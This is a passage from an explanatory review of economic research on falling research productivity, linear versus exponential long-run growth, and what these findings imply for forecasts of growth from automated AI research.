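Cotton is the clearest exception to the decline. When crop protection research is included, research effort rose only 1.7-fold in forty years. The growth rate of yields rose by more than that, so research productivity increased, although it fell when only seed research is counted. Research productivity in cancer, including breast cancer, increased substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first. Research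 productivity for new drugs had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was only a factor of 5 below its 1970 level.

The firm data are probably the weakest evidence. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and successful young firms usually grow more slowly as they mature, which would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 7.8 percent a year in census data on manufacturers, and 6 percent a year when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also used census data on manufacturers and found that the returns to research had risen sharply.

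### Why chips have a fast decline but a low β

In the semi-endogenous model with λ at 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology grows, so

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For chips, research productivity fell about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors grew 35 percent a year:

β = 7 / 35 = 0.2

For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5 percent a year while TFP grew about 1.5 percent:

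β = 5 / 1.5 = 3.3

The published 3.1 is slightly lower because it uses unrounded figures.

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though diminishing returns are much milder in chips, because transistor counts double far more often than total factor productivity. Each doubling of the number of transistors lowers research productivity by only 13 percent (a factor of 2^0.2), but the number doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which compounds to the 18-fold fall. Total factor productivity takes more than forty years to double, and a single doubling lowers research productivity by a factor of almost nine (2^3.1).

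Chip research productivity fell quickly because chips improved quickly, and that pace required a growing amount of research. Bloom and colleagues think the research grew because so many industries use computers. Demand for better chips rose so fast that companies kept paying for more research, even though each researcher achieved a smaller percentage improvement.

Forecasts based only on the yearly decline can therefore be wrong. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the halving of economy-wide research productivity every 13 years in an argument against explosive growth from AI. But the 13-year figure depends on how fast technology advanced in the past. If machines greatly increased research effort, technology would advance faster and research productivity would halve sooner. Growth might still speed up, depending on β and on how fast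 the machines multiplied.

If λ is 1, the returns to research, r, equal 1/β, which is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. Doubling all the research ever done would then make chip technology 32 times better, which is five doublings, but would raise TFP by only about 25 percent.

β also determines how long a boost to growth lasts. Jones considers an economy that normally grows 1 percent a year, and supposes that a permanent increase in the share of people doing research raises growth to 2 percent. If β is 3, half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years. If β is 0.2, that takes 203 years. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether research on AI software is more like chip research or more like research in the economy as a whole.

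This comparison depends on how technology is measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make the chip twice as valuable, and with a measure that grew half as fast, β would be twice as high. The paper's appendix also has estimates based on TFP in the semiconductor industry, which give a β of about 0.3. This is still only about a tenth of the figure for the whole economy, so the choice of measure does not explain most of the gap.

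### Should economists measure progress in percentages?

Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow produces constant percentage growth. If researchers make the same absolute improvement every year, percentage growth falls, and so does measured research productivity. Some critics think this definition makes the conclusion that productivity has fallen almost automatic.

In *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, DeLong (2017) found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He was not surprised that, by the draft's figure, going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. In a second comment, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he accepted that progress was getting harder by the paper's measure but asked why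 that should be the benchmark.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated how much the result depends on the definition of an idea. Chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Both results come from the same chip data, so the data cannot show which definition is right.

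Bloom and colleagues largely concede this in the paper. They call their definition "clearly just a convenient definition" and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They also argue that better measures of output are unlikely to reverse their result. Research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to be constant, true growth rates would have to double just as often. Correcting for growth that was undercounted by the same amount every year would not reverse the result. This is a good answer to people who think the statistics miss some progress, but not to DeLong, who doubts that percentages are the right measure.

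His objection matters for chips but much less for the economy as a whole. The absolute improvement per researcher rises as technology advances only if β is below 1. β is 0.2 for chips, close to 1 in most of the estimates for firms, and about 3 for the whole economy. Jones notes that a β of about 3 means even constant absolute gains are getting harder to achieve. The raw figures show the same pattern. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while its growth rate fell by almost half, so the absolute gain in a typical year less than doubled. With 23 times as much research, the absolute gain per researcher fell by more than a factor of ten.

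Research productivity for crops also falls when yield gains are measured in absolute terms. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields grew by about the same number of bushels or pounds every year, yet Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages. Counting absolute gains would reduce the fall for corn seeds from 52-fold to about 23-fold, which is still steep.

Guzey and colleagues have a better case on medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched to measuring absolute gains because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. If economists choose whichever measure of progress has been steady, they nearly guarantee that output looks flat, and estimated research productivity then depends only on the number of researchers. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, research productivity in medicine rose 1.2-fold between 1975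 and 2006. That assumption is plausible, since the risk of death rises steeply with age. The medical results therefore show that each extra year of life takes more research to gain, but not necessarily that medical ideas are becoming rarer.

Forecasters do not need to define what an idea is. With β at 0.2, the same equation gives both the 18-fold fall in percentage growth per chip researcher and the roughly 64,000-fold rise in transistors per researcher. It predicts the same future chips whichever measure a forecaster calls research productivity.

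## Are ideas harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

Research productivity has fallen, but economists disagree about why, and forecasts for machine researchers depend on the cause. The easy discoveries may already have been made, in which case machines will also struggle to find the rest. Scientists may need longer to learn what others already know, which machines could do much faster. The average researcher may have become less able as research expanded. Or researchers may have as many good ideas as ever while firms turn fewer of them into output, and then even many more ideas from machines might add little to growth.

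Data on total research effort and TFP cannot separate these explanations. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine may be at fault, but the car may also be climbing a hill. The essay points out that Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap to β. Suppose instead that 1 percent more ideas raises TFP by θ (theta) percent, where θ need not be 1. Steady growth is then

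TFP growth = θ × λ × growth rate of S / β

If research effort grows 4.5 percent a year and TFP grows 1.5 percent, we can infer only that θλ/β is one third. If λ is 1, then β could be 3 and θ could be 1, or β could be 1 and θ could be one third. In the second case, ideas are only somewhat harder to find, but each one adds less to TFP.

Doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by 26 percent whether ideas have become harder to find or harder to turn into growth. Forecasters therefore need to know the cause only if machines would remove it, or if it has worsened over time for reasons unrelated to the stock of ideas.

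### Easy discoveries and long training

The simplest explanation for declining research productivity is that people make the easy discoveries first. In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random, and better ideas are rarer whether a person or a machine draws them. Machines would therefore add to research effort without lowering β. The best evidence for this explanation is that research productivity has fallen even within narrow technologies such as computer chips.

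Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the semi-endogenous model) proposed another explanation in a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising and working in larger teams. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older at their first invention and teams were getting larger. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, note that he used a model, not data on output, to connect these patterns to economic growth.

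Longer training alone probably explains little of the decline. A scientist who starts inventing at 25 and retires at 65 has forty productive years. Starting at 35 cuts that by a quarter, whereas research productivity in the whole American economy fell by a factor of 41. Unless the lost years are by far the most creative, most of the burden would have to come from specialisation, for example because a problem that one inventor could once solve now needs a team of four.

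AI could relieve much of this burden. Each generation of people has to be educated again, but developers can train an AI model once and run many copies that all start with what it learned. A model that knows several fields might also do the work of a team of specialists. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of β, AI will face a lower β than people do, and forecasts based on past research will be too pessimistic. AI would help less in fields where researchers learn mainly through laboratory practice, since a model cannot get that knowledge by reading.

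### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10 to 37 percent, and the share working as researchers more than doubled. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this expansion brought in less able people, and estimate that the average researcher's ability fell by 49 percent over the period.

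Nobody has measured researchers' ability over six decades, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. Earnings among college graduates became much more unequal as colleges expanded, as one would expect if the additional graduates were less able than the earlier ones. Among workers they followed between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Almost all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the growth of college education, but graduates also became less likely to go into research, which slightly raised the average.

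This lowers the estimate of β. The number of researchers grew 2.6 percent a year, but a halving of their ability over 57 years subtracts about 1.2 percentage points from that, so effective research effort grew only about 1.4 percent a year. With TFP growing 1.5 percent a year, β falls from about 1.7 to 0.9. If the population grows 1 percent a year, predicted long-run growth rises from 0.58 to 1.08 percent a year.

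The correction matters less if research effort grew faster than Ekerdt and Wu assume. Effort grows much faster in Bloom and colleagues' figures, and a similar adjustment there lowered β by only about a fifth. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a halving of ability also leaves most of the decline unexplained.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the whole increase in inequality among graduates reflects differences in ability. If new technology or higher pay at the top also increased inequality, ability fell by less than estimated. Other evidence still suggests a decline. In an appendix to a newer version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare test scores from two surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores did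 not fall in this way.

The appendix also compares inventors by the decade of their first patent. In their first ten years, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Adding controls for technical field and team size hardly changes the gap. But the burden of knowledge could produce the same pattern, since inventors with more to learn may take longer to become productive.

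Machine researchers would not have this problem, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. Past data would then understate what a given increase in machine researchers could achieve. But identical copies might duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ.

### More patents per dollar of research

Fort and colleagues question whether ideas have become harder to find. They separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues treat as one: turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they link to census records on American private employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar puzzle that research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

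Fort and colleagues find no general decline in the first step, turning research into ideas. By the 2010s, firms obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research as in the late 1970s. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.5 percent at the start of the period and 4.6 percent at the end.

Fort and colleagues also count breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, because more patents would mean little if each were less important. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged as personal computers and the internet spread, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. Asterisk reported a threefold increase, based on the 2025 version of the paper. The rise and fall suggests that a new field can produce a burst of ideas before it matures, so ideas could become harder to find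 within each field without a clear decline overall.

Earlier studies may have found a decline in patents per research dollar because they covered too few firms. The ratio does fall among publicly listed companies, but their share of patents is shrinking. Manufacturers' share has also dropped, from more than 70 percent to 30 percent. Much of the growth has been in information and professional services, which studies of manufacturing miss.

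One of the more direct tests does show a decline. Fort and colleagues estimated 18 trends in patenting, using several measures of patents and research and controlling for each firm's research effort. Only two fell significantly, but one of those was for ordinary patents, whose number grew more slowly from 1977 on than would be expected from research spending alone.

The second step, from a firm's patents to its growth, also shows no sign of weakening. In the late 1970s, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. This is a correlation, and firms may patent more because they are successful.

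### Do these results contradict Bloom and colleagues?

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar of research, not percentage growth per unit of research effort. In Romer's model, where β is 0, patents per dollar should rise as fast as the stock of ideas. If they rise more slowly, β is above 0.

Suppose the stock of ideas doubled while patents per unit of research rose 1.5-fold. In the semi-endogenous model with λ at 1, ideas per researcher grow in proportion to A^(1−β), so 2^(1−β) = 1.5 and β is about 0.4. If the stock quadrupled instead, β would be about 0.7. Patents per dollar can therefore rise even while constant percentage growth takes ever more research. Such a rise is evidence against a β above 1 for patents, but not against semi-endogenous growth.

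Fort and colleagues' own estimates of growth raise the same problem. Patents account for between 1 and 4 percentage points of the patenting firms' sales growth in each five-year period, with no clear upward trend. Research spending almost tripled, so one would expect patents to contribute much more if each dollar still bought as much growth. Fort and colleagues offer several explanations. More research raises the number of new patents but need not raise the growth rate of a firm's whole stock of patents, and the returns to research are irregular. They also count only sales by American establishments, although many firms now design products in the United States and make them abroad.

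### Are patents a fair count of ideas?

Patents miss many ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and a better way to organise a warehouse may never become a patent. If most of the ideas that drive growth are unpatented, they could be getting harder to find even while patents are not. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think the steady link between patents and growth makes it less worrying.

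Patents can also overstate the flow of ideas. A firm may build a "patent thicket" by patenting many small variations of a product to keep competitors out. Fort and colleagues therefore exclude firms' citations to their own patents, and still find that citations per research dollar increased. This makes thickets less likely to explain the whole rise in patents. But the correction is imperfect, because competitors may also cite the patents that block them.

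Defensive research, which firms do to block competitors, could explain part of the fall in research productivity because it adds little to total output. There is little evidence on how large this effect is. AI systems that do research could increase it by making defensive patents cheaper for every firm at once. A forecaster who counted those patents as ideas would predict too much growth.

The stock market gives another measure of a patent's worth. According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the paper found that the average patent adds less to its owner's share price than it used to. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less. It could equally mean that the average patent is less useful, and share prices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

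### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They scored each work by how later authors cited it, and average scores fell steeply. If later authors cite a paper but not the older papers it drew on, the paper seems to have replaced them, and its score is close to 1. If they cite both, the paper has added to an existing line of work, and its score is close to −1.

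Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline came from faulty data. A cited work with no references of its own automatically scores 1, and the databases list no references for many works, especially older ones, even though most of the original documents contain them. As the records improved, fewer works received a false score of 1, so the average fell. Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains when they leave these works out and use their critics' preferred data and method. Both sides could be partly right if missing references exaggerated a real but smaller decline.

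Other measures of science do not depend on this score. In a review for the OECD, M. Clancy of the Institute for Progress reports that nearly 90 percent of science Nobel prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years, compared with about half today. Scientists have also cited recent papers less since the 1960s, and the variety of phrases in paper titles has declined since 2005. None of these measures is conclusive. For example, Nobel committees may have a longer queue of good discoveries to reward, which would delay prizes even if science were thriving.

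If patents have become less disruptive, their number could rise while economic growth stays slow. Fort and colleagues' count of breakthroughs does not support this explanation, since breakthroughs per dollar ended higher than they began. The cause of any decline in disruptiveness would also matter for automated research. Clancy lists several explanations other than the depletion of ideas, including older scientists, firms' retreat from basic research and the pressure to collect citations. Automation might avoid the effects of ageing, but laboratories that chose projects for their citations could direct machines towards the same safe work.

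### Have markets become worse at spreading good ideas?

If firms' own patents still raise their growth, something else must explain why growth has been slow. Fort and colleagues calculated the growth in sales per worker that remains after allowing for a firm's patents, size and age. This remaining growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily, which suggests a problem common to all firms. But by the end of the study period it had only fallen back to about its level in 1977–82, when productivity growth was very weak. A change in census coverage also exaggerates the peak around 1990.

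One possible explanation is a decline in allocative efficiency, the extent to which the most productive firms win the most business. Suppose one firm produces $100 of output per hour of work and another produces $50. If the more productive firm employs 70 percent of the workers, average output is $85 an hour. If its share falls to half, the average falls to $75, even though neither firm has become less productive. Asterisk describes a 2017 study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found in census data that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share.

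Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates compared possible reasons why competition had weakened, such as taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. According to Asterisk, almost all of the decline came from lagging firms catching up with the leaders less often. Akcigit and Ates interpret this as knowledge spreading more slowly. Asterisk objects that their model measures only how often firms catch up, which could fall for other reasons, such as leaders using their market power to keep competitors small.

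*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, adds demographic change and rent-seeking to the list. Slower workforce growth has reduced the number of new firms, and market leaders tend to have more political connections but innovate less. Clancy also cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the TFP slowdown since 2000 to spending on services and to workers moving between regions less often.

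Markets could plausibly explain much of the recent slowdown, but they are a poor explanation for the long fall in research productivity. Most of that fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, not from slower TFP growth. Markets could account for it only if TFP would otherwise have grown by dozens of percent a year. The market explanation is more plausible over Fort and colleagues' shorter period. If research spending triples and research productivity stays constant, growth that starts at 1 percent should rise to 3 percent, so a market drag of 2 points would cancel the increase.

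The evidence from chips is also hard to reconcile with the market explanation, because Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on each chip rather than chip makers' sales. Worse allocation lowers the level of productivity, so it slows growth only while allocation keeps getting worse.

The effect of automating research depends on how the market problem reduces growth. It might subtract a fixed amount, whatever the number of ideas. Suppose TFP grew 1.5 percent a year but would have grown 2 percent without the problem, while research effort grew 4.5 percent. Then β is 4.5 / 2 = 2.25 instead of 3, and doubling research effort would eventually raise TFP by 36 percent instead of 26 percent. Automated research would therefore raise TFP more than the usual estimate implies. But if the problem is that ideas no longer spread from one firm to another, machines' ideas will not spread either, and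 each will add less to growth than ideas did in the past.

Fort and colleagues' evidence cannot distinguish between these cases. A firm's own patents still predict its growth, but much of the value of a non-rival idea comes from its use by other firms. If these spillovers have weakened, the effect would appear in their estimates as part of the growth that remains after accounting for patents. The Economic Innovation Group therefore expects AI's ideas to face many of the old barriers, but it accepts that AI could also raise growth in other ways, such as by making goods and services cheaper to provide.

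The explanations are compatible, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Implication for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Easy discoveries run out | Bloom and colleagues find falling research productivity even within single technologies | Machines add research effort but face the same β |
| The burden of knowledge grows | Benjamin Jones finds older first-time inventors and larger teams | Machines that learn once and share what they know could face a lower β |
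| The average researcher is less able | Ekerdt and Wu estimate a fall of about half since 1960 | Past data understate the returns, because copies of a model are equally able |
| Firms do more defensive research | Little direct evidence; patent thickets are one example | Machines could produce many more patents with little extra growth |
| Ideas spread less, or the best firms gain less business | Fort and colleagues find declining growth after allowing for patents; Decker and colleagues find that less productive firms gained market share | Machines' ideas add less to growth if they do not spread, but more than the usual β implies if the drag is a fixed amount |

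## Is long-run growth steady, linear or accelerating?

Forecasting AI's effect on growth requires a baseline forecast of growth without AI. A baseline extrapolated from the past depends on the measure and the starting date. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since the 1870s. Total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by roughly the same absolute amount each year since the 1930s, so its percentage growth has been falling. Growth in world population and output accelerated for about ten thousand years, until birth rates fell. The baseline could therefore be steady growth, a gradual slowdown or explosive growth within decades.

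### Two percent a year for 150 years

American growth has stayed fairly close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Jones. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost 20-fold over the whole period. Boppart and Klenow (2026) point out in *Chapter 13*, a set of lecture slides, that the average over 200 years is only about 1.5 percent. Growth therefore accelerated before it became steady. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, puts growth in income per person at 0.5 percent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 percent by its end.

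Electricity, cars and computers all spread during those 150 years, and none lifted growth far above 2 percent for long, though they may have kept it from falling. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that a technology may transform daily life without raising the growth rate.

It is harder to conclude that machine researchers would have no effect on growth. American research effort grew about 4.5 percent a year between the 1930s and the 2000s without speeding up growth. That record doesn't show what would happen if research effort grew 50 percent a year, because it includes no decade of such rapid increase.

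### TFP as a straight line

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that economists see a slowdown in American TFP only because they expect its percentage growth to be constant. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of almost 2.5 percent a year at first. After forty years TFP had doubled, so the same increase was about 1.2 percent, and after sixty years it was 1 percent.

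Incomes still rise by more each year, because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more equipment. If capital's share of income is a third, output per hour grows in proportion to A^1.5. Holding population constant, Philippon's linear forecast puts American GDP in 2060 at 59 percent above its 2020 level, with a range of 42 to 76 percent, which implies average growth of about 1.2 percent a year. Constant percentage growth of about 1.7 percent a year would roughly double GDP over the same period, with the increase ranging from 60 to 160 percent.

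A straight line and an exponential curve fit TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, so only their forecasts distinguish them. The straight line predicts the next 36 years well, while the exponential curve ends up far too high.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare an additive model, in which TFP rises each year by an amount b plus noise, with an exponential model, in which it rises by a percentage g plus noise. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of the semi-endogenous model.) Both b and g can drift over time. For each year since 1890, they estimate b and g from the data up to that year and calculate how probable different levels of TFP ten years later are under each model. A model scores well if the level that TFP actually reached had a high probability under it.

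Let D be the additive model's lead, measured as the sum of its log scores minus the sum of the exponential model's. Jones and colleagues start with a weight of only 10 percent on the additive model and update it as follows:

weight on additive model = 0.1 · e^(D/4) / (0.1 · e^(D/4) + 0.9)

The standard Bayesian formula uses D instead of D/4, but it exaggerates the certainty of the result because it assumes that one of the two models is exactly right. Dividing by four reduces this overconfidence, and D must then reach about 27 before the weight reaches 99 percent. The weight stayed near 10 percent until the 1970s because TFP grew too slowly before 1930 to distinguish a line from a curve, and neither model could predict the jump in the 1930s. It then climbed to almost 100 percent and has stayed there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

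The additive model's ten-year forecasts were also more accurate. With TFP in 1890 set to 1 (it is now about 8), its typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model. Its error was smaller in 22 of 23 countries. The results from countries other than the United States are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of these countries were catching up with the United States after World War II, and catch-up growth slows whichever model is right.

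### Does the noise explain the result?

*Report likelihood ratios*, a critique of Philippon's 2022 paper, attributes most of the linear model's success to its treatment of noise. American TFP growth has become less volatile since the 1950s. A linear model allows for this because shocks of a constant absolute size become smaller percentages as TFP rises, whereas an exponential model with constant percentage shocks does not.

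When both models assumed constant volatility, the American data since 1954 were about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. When both allowed volatility to decline, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise someone's confidence in linear growth from 50 percent to only 61 percent.

In the later paper, Jones and colleagues let volatility change up to three times in both models, and the weight on the additive model still ended near 100 percent. Their comparison of forecast errors also does not depend on how well a model predicts the amount of noise, so noise probably does not explain their whole result. But they compared only two extremes, and they concede that the data could fit a curve that bends less than an exponential. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they describe American TFP growth as "conditionally additive".

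The result also depends on what counts as TFP. Philippon's main series includes gains from better education, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics removes them. With TFP in 1948 set to 1, the bureau's index rose by an average of 0.024 a year before 1973 and 0.013 a year since. Adding back the bureau's estimates for skills removes about half of this drop. On that index, linear growth accounts for only part of the slowdown. Philippon warns that growth could fall further if people cannot repeat the educational gains of the twentieth century.

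### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line cannot describe the distant past, because extending the American trend of 1890 backwards would put TFP at zero in 1831. Philippon therefore allows for rare breaks at which the yearly increment jumps. For the period before 1890, he uses British GDP per person as a rough proxy for TFP. The table sets each country's TFP in 1890 to 1.

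| Period | Country | Yearly rise in TFP | As a share of TFP at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

Philippon links the break around 1930 to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and the one around 1830 to the industrial revolution. The first break is harder to explain. People may have started working longer hours, which would raise GDP per person just as better technology would.

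Breaks also make a model more flexible. A line with three breaks has 11 adjustable parameters, including the break dates and the volatility in each period, while a plain exponential has two. *Report likelihood ratios* gave the exponential model the same number of breaks and found that it fitted the long British series far better than the linear model did. The exact size of this advantage is unreliable because the software had trouble finding the best break dates. The evidence for linear growth is therefore much stronger for the United States since the 1930s than for earlier centuries.

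### What linear growth implies about research

Philippon also finds one implication of exponential growth hard to believe. If the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, output per hour would now be twice as high under exponential growth, because every later gain would have built on a higher level. Under linear growth, GDP would be only about 15 percent higher.

He adds that exponential growth requires inventions to improve the process of invention itself. If a microscope helps chemists find new drugs, those drugs would also have to help people build better microscopes. In services, he considers this almost impossible without "a true AI revolution".

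These arguments count against Romer's model, but much less against the semi-endogenous one, in which the effect of an early boost also fades. In the semi-endogenous model, technology rises each year by

δ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Semi-endogenous growth can look linear for decades. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology rises by a constant amount each year if research effort quadruples each time technology doubles. TFP doubled in the forty years after 1947, so research effort growing about 3.5 percent a year would have produced a straight line. On that line, TFP rises by only half over the next forty years, so research effort needs to grow only 2 percent a year. Growth in the American research workforce did slow in roughly this way.

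Jones and colleagues instead take constant increments as a sign that β is about 1. This follows only if effective research effort has been constant, and they think the official figures miss much of the effort behind innovation. Philippon accepts that linear growth does not explain the fall in research productivity.

The linear forecast therefore applies if research effort keeps growing by a few percent a year. It does not rule out faster growth if machines multiply that effort. Past breaks in the trend suggest what a large but ordinary technological revolution might do. Philippon puts the chance of a break at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, or 12 to 22 percent over 25 years. A break as large as the one in the 1930s would raise TFP growth to about 3.3 percent a year at first. That is several times today's rate, but far below the 30 percent annual growth in world output that Davidson (2021), in *Could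 Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls explosive.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and better technology led mainly to larger populations. Kremer combined this observation with the non-rivalry of ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast:

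growth rate of A = g · P

Here P is the population and g is a constant for how inventive each person is. Better technology then supports more people. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional person lowers average income, and the population grows until income is back at subsistence. If land receives a third of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people, so

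growth rate of P = 3 · g · P

A larger population therefore grows faster. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the population would become infinite at a finite date.

Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years. The population grew less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04 percent from then until the year 1, 0.07 percent from the year 1 to 1600, and 2 percent in the 1960s. On average, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The early estimates are rough, but the acceleration is much too large to be explained by measurement error.

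He also found a natural experiment. Around the end of the ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions had more people and so should have advanced faster. By 1500 the order of technological development matched the order of land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. Tasmania was fourth, where people lacked boomerangs and could not make fire, and Flinders Island was last, where the people had died out. The chance of five regions lining up this way at random is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so the match is only suggestive.

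Past acceleration is hard to reconcile with modern estimates of β. In the general version of Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to P^(λ − β/3), and an exponent of about 1 fits his data. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the exponent is 0, and the population would have grown at a constant rate. Kremer can match both ancient and modern growth with a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. If those values are wrong, something besides population must have made people more inventive over time, such as writing, printing or better institutions.

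### An explosion in 2047?

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies world output instead of population. Societies can use output to support more people, and they can also invest it in equipment, skills and research. In Roodman's example, an economy that doubles its workers, equipment and skills doubles its output. If it doubles its technology too, output quadruples. Investing the same share of this larger output then triples every input, and output rises ninefold.

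Roodman fitted a model in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks can speed it up or slow it down. The data run from 10,000 BC, when world output was about $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $74 trillion. The model predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

The model fits the overall curve well but misses important parts of it. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Growth was again surprisingly fast up to 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly slow since 1990. The long data series is also not independent of Kremer's evidence, because most estimates of output before 1800 are population figures multiplied by an income near subsistence.

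Roodman thinks the model predicts infinite output because it leaves out something that would eventually matter, such as the time people need to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. In the technical version of the paper, he concludes that the model's good fit to history suggests instability more than inevitable endless growth.

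### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's full model explains why the acceleration stopped. Populations take time to grow, so income rises above subsistence once technology improves quickly enough. At first, richer families have more surviving children. But as incomes keep rising, parents' time becomes more valuable and children's education more important, so people choose smaller families and better technology no longer produces more inventors.

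In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the past trend in world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

Davidson argues that falling birth rates can explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years but then held steady in rich countries for 150. If so, 2 percent is not a natural limit, and growth could accelerate again if rising output again led to more researchers. But the additional researchers in the historical evidence were all people, so that evidence cannot show how productive machines would be in their place.

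### Growth without AI

Semi-endogenous theory predicts that growth will slow markedly if people remain the only researchers. Charles Jones attributes the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s to five sources.

| Source | Percentage points a year | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | Until years of schooling stop rising |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Until the share stops rising |
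| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | Until the share stops rising |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 | Until nothing is left to reallocate |
| Population growth | 0.3 | As long as the population grows |

Population growth is the only source of growth that can continue indefinitely. If it were the only one left, long-run growth would be 0.3 percent a year, and income would take more than 200 years to double instead of 35. Education has already started to level off. Americans born in the 1970s received almost 14 years of schooling, about twice as many as those born in the 1880s, but later generations have not received more.

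Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that 1 percent more researchers eventually raise income by a third of a percent, and attributes the growth in ideas that population growth doesn't explain to the rising share of people in research. If the effect on income were two-thirds of a percent instead, population growth would account for about 0.7 points and the rising research share for 0.3. Long-run growth would then be 0.7 percent a year.

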